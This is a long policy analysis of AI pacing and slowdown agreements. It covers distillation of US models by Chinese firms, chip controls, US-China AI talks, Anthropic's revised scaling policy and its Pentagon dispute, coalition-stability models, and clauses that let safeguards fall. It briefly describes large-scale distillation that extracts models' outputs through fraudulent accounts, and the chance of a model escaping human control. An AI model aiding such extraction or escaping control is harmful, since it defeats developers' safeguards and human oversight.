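In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to extract their models' abilities, Lawfare reported. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, the White House accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract such abilities. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said these firms had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. At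 the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects them. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of this table converts them to daily averages. All the totals are minimums.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
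|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

China's Ministry of Commerce calls the accusations groundless and describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The foreign ministry attributes the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". In July, Beijing accused American companies of training their models on Chinese ones (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

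Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate but objects to developers doing it secretly and without permission. The argument about pacing depends on how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation, not on whether the practice is theft.

The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes the more modest claim that distillation partly explains their rapid progress. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is right, because they count conversations rather than measure how much a model learned from them. EconoTimes makes a similar point about China's AI industry as a whole.

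In early 2025 Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. By July 2026 he was arguing against treating Chinese open models as tainted by unproven allegations, as *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports. He could consistently believe the charge against DeepSeek and doubt later ones. But the less weight he gives distillation, the stronger his case against pacing becomes, because a Chinese developer that doesn't rely on American models is more likely to overtake them.

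### Why a copier would slow down too

A leading developer uses a great deal of computing power to find out how to make a model solve harder problems. A follower can then collect the model's answers, and where possible its reasoning, and train on them. The agencies say this saves the follower research, computing and electricity costs. But because the answers show only what the leader's model can already do, they help the follower come close to that level and are much less useful for going beyond it. A six-month delay to the leader's next model therefore also delays the follower's next batch of examples by six months.

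Bessent argued in September that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). If he is right, American companies could lose their lead in a slowdown, but Chinese companies could not pull ahead of them. Critics of pacing can't easily accept this view and also claim that a slowdown would hand China the lead. They would have to argue that Chinese developers copy because it is cheap, and would do their own research if there were nothing left to copy.

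The case of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, suggests that a Chinese company can develop models without copying rivals'. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the report is accurate, it partly supports both sides, because giving up distillation slowed ByteDance but didn't stop it from developing models.

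American safeguards may soon provide better evidence of how much these companies depend on distillation. In October Anthropic said that early results showed its new measures had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, the ones that relied on it most should fall further behind over the following months, while a company that never used it should not. If they keep pace, they probably depended on it less than the agencies thought. The test will be imperfect because the companies can still train on data they have already collected, turn to other American models, or get Claude's answers indirectly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that it is much harder to stop someone from buying conversations that other customers have had with a model.

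Blocking distillation should lengthen the American lead, because followers have to do more of their own work. A larger lead would help a coalition that wants to slow down safely. But once followers have learned to manage without American outputs, their progress will depend less on how fast American models improve, so a later slowdown by the coalition would do less to slow them.

### Chips as a separate limit

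A shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back whether or not American companies slow down. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, its second-best AI chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had tightened the rules that week, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Chinese developers' shortage of computing power will matter most if they catch up with Western developers and have nothing left to copy, but the shortage may not last. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own. If they succeed, the United States will lose a way to slow them down. But they are passing up computing power they could buy now, which makes them less likely to overtake Western developers soon and more likely to be able to later.

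American restraint could still let Chinese developers overtake, but only if the restraint lasted longer than the American lead and those developers could do frontier research on their own with the chips available to them. Evidence from 2026 shows that several of them copied American models heavily, but not what they could do without copying.

### What members can do without China

Supporters of Western agreements can also reply that much of their value doesn't depend on staying ahead of China or on China taking part.

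American companies train most of the world's largest models and have most of the computing power. An agreement among them therefore covers most frontier training, but a much smaller share of the models that people download. Leavy points out that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, although these weren't all different users, since one company can download the same model many times.

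Some safeguards slow developers little or not at all, and a few help protect Western developers' lead. Anthropic's measures against distillation block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, though some software developers had to adapt their products. Better protection against theft also helps preserve that lead. Safeguards that use staff or computing power slow a company somewhat, but less than an agreed limit on capabilities would.

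Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) that if the United States alone halted AI development, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. By that estimate, including China would make the delay about four times as long. That is a strong argument for trying to bring China in, but the United States might still gain about six months by halting alone.

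### Credibility and bargaining power

Supporters of pacing also hope that a domestic agreement would make an international one easier to reach. The United States can hardly ask China to limit its companies if it has no way to limit its own. If American developers already had embedded evaluators and agreed ways to measure progress, American negotiators could offer China terms that both sides knew how to check.

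Critics can reply that a country gives up bargaining power by slowing down first. If China fears an overwhelming American lead, it might accept limits of its own in exchange for an American slowdown, but it has no reason to make that trade if the United States is slowing down anyway.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose a full American slowdown is worth 10 to China, and China would lose 6 by accepting limits in return. If China thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington could make its companies comply, the offer is worth 4 and China refuses. If American companies set up monitoring that raises this chance to 80 percent, the offer is worth 8 and China accepts. But if the companies also carry out half of the slowdown unconditionally, only the other half is left to trade, so the offer is worth 0.8 × 5, or 4, and China refuses.

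A coalition that wants a deal with China should therefore build the means to slow down, show that they work, and make most of the slowdown itself conditional on what China does. It can still slow down briefly for its own safety, since it would have most of the slowdown left to offer. Washington also has other things to trade. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models and the connection with chip export controls among the issues the two governments need to address.

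The worry about bargaining power assumes that Washington wants to make such a trade. At Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government has announced negotiations over the pace of development, so American companies would not undermine any by slowing down now.

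### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have agreed on much less than some of the headlines suggest, and they have put only part of it in writing.

US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, calls the Lima affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington, but Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks again.

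The clearest result came from the US-China summit in Washington in September. The White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council published almost the same words a day later (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The texts differ slightly: the next exchange is due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one, and the term super intelligence appears only in the American version. Because both governments published the commitment, each can hold the other to it, but it commits them only to talk. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

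The leaders went further in their remarks at Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the phrase as "minimum guardrails". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

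A spoken agreement between two presidents gives officials something to build on, but without a written text, each side can later describe it differently or forget it. A rule about military decisions also wouldn't affect how quickly companies in either country develop AI or what they test for.

The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps because it doesn't require either side to slow down or trust the other. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's computers, the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries says their dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. The channel fits that description, provided each side responds when the other contacts it.

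### Which commitments keep their value

American and European companies can get most of the benefit of several commitments without China. These commitments include monitoring their own AI agents, protecting models against theft and distillation, admitting embedded evaluators, reporting incidents to one another and giving defenders early access to powerful tools. Safety research also remains useful, and Chinese developers can use it even if they never sign an agreement.

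A short slowdown is still useful as long as it is much shorter than the companies' lead over Chinese developers and they use the time for safety work. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build better ones easily meets these conditions. A slowdown of a year or more probably doesn't, unless Chinese developers depend on American models more than anyone has yet shown.

Promises to refuse help with cyberattacks or biological weapons still limit casual misuse, but they do little against determined attackers once a Chinese developer offers an equally capable model as a free download. An open-ended promise to stop at a fixed level of capability depends most on what China does. If a Chinese developer passed that level, the agreement's members would have to break the promise or fall further behind, so they would need either China's agreement or a clear rule for when the promise lapses.

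## Whether restraint hands business and influence to rivals

A developer that holds back may fall behind competitors in its own country long before a Chinese company overtakes it. It can lose customers, revenue, researchers, its place at the front of the field, or influence over governments. Any of these losses would hurt the company and could, but wouldn't necessarily, raise the total risk from AI.

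### Customers, researchers and influence

Lost customers can cause leakage, but the money they take to a rival makes little difference unless the business is very large. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful company turns away $500 million of business a year. A careless rival wins 60 percent of it and spends a third of that, $100 million, on research. If the rival already spends $10 billion a year on research, the extra money raises its budget by 1 percent, which buys at most about four extra days of progress a year. If the careful company turned away $20 billion a year, the rival would gain up to five months. Companies' accounts would show how much business moved and what the winners spent the money on.

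Researchers who want to study the most capable models may leave a company that falls behind. If they join a less careful developer, they raise the risk by making its models more powerful, but they may do more good than before by working on safety, because that developer has more to fix. Even if nobody leaves, the careful company's safety team has to study weaker models than the ones that matter most. Records of who changed jobs after a company slowed down, and what they worked on next, would help show which effect is larger.

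Influence is harder to measure than lost business but could matter most, because one law or purchasing rule can affect every developer. If officials stop consulting a careful company, they may get their idea of what is practical from companies with weaker safeguards. Researchers could check whose advice officials followed before and after a company lost access. They should be wary of the company's own account, since a developer that wants to keep racing has a motive to believe its influence is valuable. The developer may also give up the positions it wanted to promote in order to keep that influence.

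### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic cited the risk of falling behind when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. In September 2023 it had been the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if they weren't ready.

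The promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. It also thought one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more advanced models alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report that found no one could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

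The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic's argument applies best to a long pause by a company whose closest rival is careless. When a leader stops, the next-fastest developer sets the pace, and it may not be the one with the weakest protections. If it is about as careful as the leader, the switch has little effect on risk. A company that pauses for a month also keeps its staff and its best model, so it can continue its safety research.

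The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's plan, whatever others do | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing safeguards | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
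| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on the threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups, with much stronger security against theft |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and get outside review | Make a strong case that even leading states, malicious employees and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

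Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has or is about to have a model in the last row of the table, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and delay if it has to. But it has not promised to delay if several developers are close together and some are careless, which is the situation it fears. In April it added that it might consider pausing in such cases too.

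### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of the policy. He wanted it to push companies to build better safeguards and to give legislators tested practices to copy. He thinks it succeeded when the goals were ambitious but achievable, as with filters that stop people from getting help with biological weapons, but that protecting models against state hackers within about two years would have required something close to a pause, possibly for years. He also thinks the promise gave staff a reason to argue that a model was below a threshold, because admitting otherwise could have halted the company's work.

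Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone today would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer joint restraint, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would welcome the chance to overtake them. He also thinks governments and rivals take a call for restraint more seriously when it comes from a company that is winning. No leading developer has tested these judgments with a long pause.

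Some critics say Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people chose jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. Critics also ask in what sense a developer is still careful if it keeps up with a careless rival by moving just as fast. It could still test its models better and guard them more closely. But if the main danger is that capabilities advance faster than anyone can make them safe, better testing may not make up for the speed.

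Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, used the exception while playing down the risk, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The new policy also requires regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work. That would cost far less than a pause and give competitors little chance to overtake it.

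### From pausing alone to pacing together

In June, less than four months after dropping its own promise, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The AI company employees who petitioned Washington in July made a similar case in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", meaning the speed-up they expect from automated AI research. They asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Willison (2026) quotes a later count of 1,324.

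The statement is good evidence that people who run these companies feel such pressure. It is weaker evidence that slowing down alone would do as much damage as they fear, because that belief also gives them an excuse not to try. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Within weeks, OpenAI reported its two-week training pause, so the pressure doesn't prevent every unilateral slowdown.

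Anthropic's calls for pacing are consistent with its February reasoning. If pausing alone hands the lead to careless developers, a company that wants to slow down should try to get the others to slow down with it. Williams and Freund had already argued that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's September plan also resembles the promise to delay while Anthropic is in the lead, but applies it to a group, which has a longer lead to use.

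Anthropic's actions since then fit the February argument less well. It delayed training its next model and adopted its 14-day wait without requiring rivals to do the same, which by that argument should help less careful developers. Most likely, Anthropic thinks it can tolerate a delay of weeks but not years. If so, the argument is a reason to avoid long unilateral pauses, but only a weak reason to avoid short ones.

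Karnofsky's expectation that rivals would exploit a pause has been only partly tested. Rivals quickly endorsed Amodei's proposal, which suggests they are more willing to cooperate than they seemed in February, but they didn't have to give anything up to endorse it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest case of a developer losing business over a safety limit began with a contract dispute. The main source for the facts up to August 2026 is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

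American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use.

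In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3 of its policy. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

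Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. A few days later the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under a law Congress wrote to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

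OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban. How much its terms differed from those Anthropic had refused is disputed. In an internal memo reported by the news site The Information, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department said they had agreed on was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

The department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. On 4 March a senior official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". In April, Anthropic began offering its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it.

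Courts have split over the government's response. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The request was still pending in late November.

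### How far OpenAI replaced Anthropic

The department found another supplier almost at once, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without advanced AI. For this contract, the share of activity that moves to outsiders in the leakage formula may have been close to 1.

It is much less clear that the switch increased risk. The department gained little freedom if OpenAI's safety layer prevents the two uses Anthropic refused, but if the layer is as weak as Amodei claimed, the department may be able to do what Anthropic would have forbidden. However, there is no public evidence of what the department would have done with Claude, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits.

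The government's behaviour also suggests that Anthropic was harder to replace than Hegseth implied. A buyer with equally good alternatives has little reason to threaten to compel a supplier, or to keep negotiating after banning it. A developer whose model is better than its rivals' can probably insist on more limits before customers leave.

The contract was small, worth at most $100 million a year. If a rival with the invented budget above had won all of it, the extra research money would have bought about one day of progress a year. Most of the financial danger came from the government's retaliation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, but a ban covering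 every military contractor could clearly cost it more than losing one contract. The district court's ruling protects Anthropic only from that kind of punishment, and the judge said the department was free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic kept its limits and criticised the government in public at the same time, so the case also can't show what would have happened to the company if it had refused more quietly. The judge found that officials wanted to make an example of it for its "arrogance". An ordinary customer that disliked a company's limits would just buy from someone else.

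A coalition might have changed the dispute, because Hegseth's bargaining position depended on having other suppliers. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all kept the same two limits as Anthropic, he would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel the companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so some of them might have welcomed such an agreement.

A separate question is whether companies should jointly oppose an elected government's lawful wishes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be certain what they may do with the technology. His objection would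 be stronger against a coalition, which would leave the government with no other supplier.

Anthropic kept some influence in Washington. It signed the White House Accord four days after losing in the appeals court. One part of the administration was treating the company as a security risk while another was consulting it on safety standards.

### Careful companies that did well

Anthropic's commercial record is the main evidence that restraint doesn't ruin a company. A month before the government's ban, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Claude as the "most powerful and popular AI system for global business". Anthropic has also announced an alliance with the accounting firm KPMG that makes Claude available to all of KPMG's more than 276,000 employees. So more than two years after adopting its safety policy, Anthropic was at or near the front of the market.

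Anthropic says it introduced its protections against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs" and without waiting for other companies. But Karnofsky reports that the work involved many teams and that customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests. Even so, the company kept the protections and continued to grow.

A reputation for caution can also attract researchers. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, left in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic the same year to concentrate on alignment, though he left about six months later. Two moves are too few to show where most researchers go, but some leading researchers do want to work for a company they consider careful.

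It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's success came from being careful, because the company also built some of the world's most capable models. Customers may have bought Claude for its abilities and tolerated the safeguards. Anthropic also never had to pause for long under its old policy, so its record shows that a company can maintain good safeguards and still do well commercially, but not that it could do so after a year's pause.

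Anthropic's recent decision to hold back general release of new frontier models may provide a better test, because it withholds something customers want. If customers switch to competitors and stay there after releases resume, Anthropic will have lost business through restraint that it may not recover. If they wait or come back, the company was freer to slow down than it thought in February.

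## Whether a partial coalition holds together and grows

Members of a voluntary safety agreement can usually leave at any time. Whether they stay depends on what each would gain by leaving, and whether outsiders join depends on what they would gain. Economists worked out both conditions for price cartels and environmental treaties long before AI companies signed safety agreements.

### When leaving pays

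Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues gave the standard test of a coalition's stability in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983). They studied cartels, where a firm that stays out can benefit from the high price without cutting its own sales. A coalition stays at its present size only if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

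*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines treaties that must serve each member's own interest because nobody can force a country to join or stay. It finds that such treaties usually keep only a few members. They can keep many only when full cooperation would benefit countries only slightly more than no cooperation.

For example, suppose each of five identical developers chooses an amount of restraint, q, which reduces its own payoff by q²/2. Each unit of restraint, whoever provides it, adds 1 to every developer's payoff. A developer acting alone stops at q = 1, because any more would reduce its payoff by more than it adds. In a coalition of k members, each unit adds k to the members' combined payoff, so the members each agree to q = k.

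| Members | Restraint per member | Total restraint | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

If all five developers join, each gets 12.5. But a developer that leaves gets 16.5, because the other four still hold back a lot. A member of a coalition of four also gains by leaving, getting 10.5 instead of 9. In a coalition of three, a member gets 6.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth developer would do worse by joining those three, although everyone would be better off if all five joined.

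In this example, a member of a coalition of k gains (k − 1)(3 − k)/2 by staying, which is negative for any k above three. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of developers, so with fifty developers the limit would still be three members, and their restraint would matter much less.

Weaker terms can keep more members in the agreement. If members go only halfway from the solo level of 1 to the level that is best for the group, all five can stay, each with restraint of 3, because a member gets 10.5 whether it stays or leaves. Total restraint is then 15, more than the 11 that three ambitious members provide but well short of the group's best total of 25. Keeping fifty developers in would produce the kind of large but shallow agreement that Barrett warned about, with terms so weak that each developer would still provide only 3, for a total of 150 out of a possible 2,500.

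The example leaves out competition for customers. An AI developer that leaves a slowdown can also take business from the remaining members, which makes leaving more attractive than it is for a country in a pollution treaty.

### Requiring a minimum number of members

Members can change these incentives by agreeing that their promises take effect only when enough developers have joined. If the agreement in the example needs all five, a developer that refuses gets 4.5 instead of 12.5, so every developer joins. If it needs four, only four join, and each developer would prefer to be the one that stays out.

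Treaties often have such rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it.

The rule works only if developers believe that the agreement would lapse. If one of the five leaves, the remaining four get 9 each by carrying on and 4.5 each by giving up, so they would rather carry on. A developer that expects this can leave safely. An automatic lapse solves the problem only if the remaining members can't quietly renew the agreement without the one that left.

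A minimum participation requirement also gives a veto to any developer whose membership is needed to meet it. A slowdown that required every leading Chinese developer to join might never begin. One that required only the leading American developers would be easier to start, but the size of their lead over everyone else would limit how much time it could gain.

### When each new member makes joining more attractive

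Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal describe the opposite pattern in *Interdependent Security* (2003). An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Each airline therefore gains more from screening when more of the others screen, and a few airlines that start may lead the rest to follow.

An AI disaster that led governments to shut down the whole industry would have the same structure. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of causing one, and a shutdown would cost each of them 100. A safeguard that costs 8 removes a developer's own chance of causing the disaster, but it saves the developer nothing if a rival causes one anyway. With u unprotected rivals, the safeguard is worth 10 × 0.9ᵘ:

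| Developers that already have the safeguard | Value to the next one | Does it pay at a cost of 8? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | No |
| 1 | 7.3 | No |
| 2 | 8.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | Yes |

No developer wants to be first or second to adopt the safeguard. But if two do, the other three gain by following, and the first two are then better off too. Two developers that expected this would have a good reason to start without waiting for the others.

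This effect is strong only when rivals are quite likely to cause a disaster. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of causing one, four unprotected rivals would reduce the safeguard's value by only 4 percent, and tipping would seldom matter.

Other features of AI agreements can produce tipping. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about threats, and a newcomer learns more from six companies than from two. Companies that use the same tests can share the cost of developing them. Labels on AI-made images become more informative as more image generators add them. Large customers and insurers might come to expect a safeguard once most developers have it, so that a developer without it loses business.

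An agreement to slow development has almost the opposite features of a forum for sharing threat information. It is expensive to keep, its benefits reach outsiders as well as members, and as more developers hold back, one that doesn't stands to gain more business and a better chance of taking the lead. Members are therefore more likely to leave it than the forum, even if the same companies belong to both.

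The Montreal Protocol made joining more attractive by restricting members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. An AI coalition could similarly reserve its defensive tools or research for members, but holdouts would then have worse safeguards, which would undermine the coalition's aim of reducing risk. Publishing safety research probably does more good than using it to recruit members. It would be better to withhold chips and commercial partnerships, though companies that jointly refused to deal with a rival could get into legal trouble.

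### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Some companies' safety policies include a marginal-risk clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparable model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models added to what competitors' models already posed. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and the other five introduced such language between February and April 2025.

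Anthropic and OpenAI had the most explicit clauses about lowering safeguards because of a rival. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI set more conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information showing that they are.

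Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that statement but had a narrower provision, which allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon assessed a model's danger partly by comparing it with what was already available. A model reached Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asked whether a model gave people material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

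Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, some of its promises to delay have depended on its competitors.

### How one release could spread

Suppose a holdout releases a free model that can help with a serious cyberattack. Other developers could then relax or reconsider their safeguards without breaking their 2025 policies. Meta could conclude that its own model with the same ability was not critical, because the attack would now be possible without it. If Meta then released that model openly, Microsoft would have another open model to compare its own with. Google might see less reason to protect an equally capable model from theft, and OpenAI could consider whether its conditions for relaxing safeguards had been met.

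Williams and colleagues warn that standards could also fall in small steps that each look harmless. In the earlier example of five equally capable developers, four block 95 percent of dangerous requests and a holdout blocks 20 percent. If users are evenly divided among the five, 20 percent of dangerous requests succeed. If one member relaxes its safeguards to block only 80 percent, the overall success rate rises by 3 points. If all four do so, it reaches 32 percent.

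The first member's change increases successful requests by 15 percent, but the fourth's increases them by only about 10 percent because the total is already higher. Each step therefore looks smaller than the last to a company that compares it with the current level of risk. All four would still have much stronger safeguards than the holdout, so they would meet that part of OpenAI's test.

The companies argue in their defence that a safeguard can become pointless. Anthropic said the extra risk from relaxing its own safeguards in such a case would be "small". In the example, a determined attacker who goes straight to the holdout succeeds 80 percent of the time, whatever the other four do. Meanwhile, the members' safeguards may block a biologist's legitimate question. A company may also be more willing to adopt a demanding safeguard if it knows it can drop it once it becomes useless.

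This defence is strongest for attacks by people who know about the holdout's model and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues point out that some attackers won't know what the model can do, or will find an open model hard to set up. Others could combine two models with different strengths. The defence also fails for accidents. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second one like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

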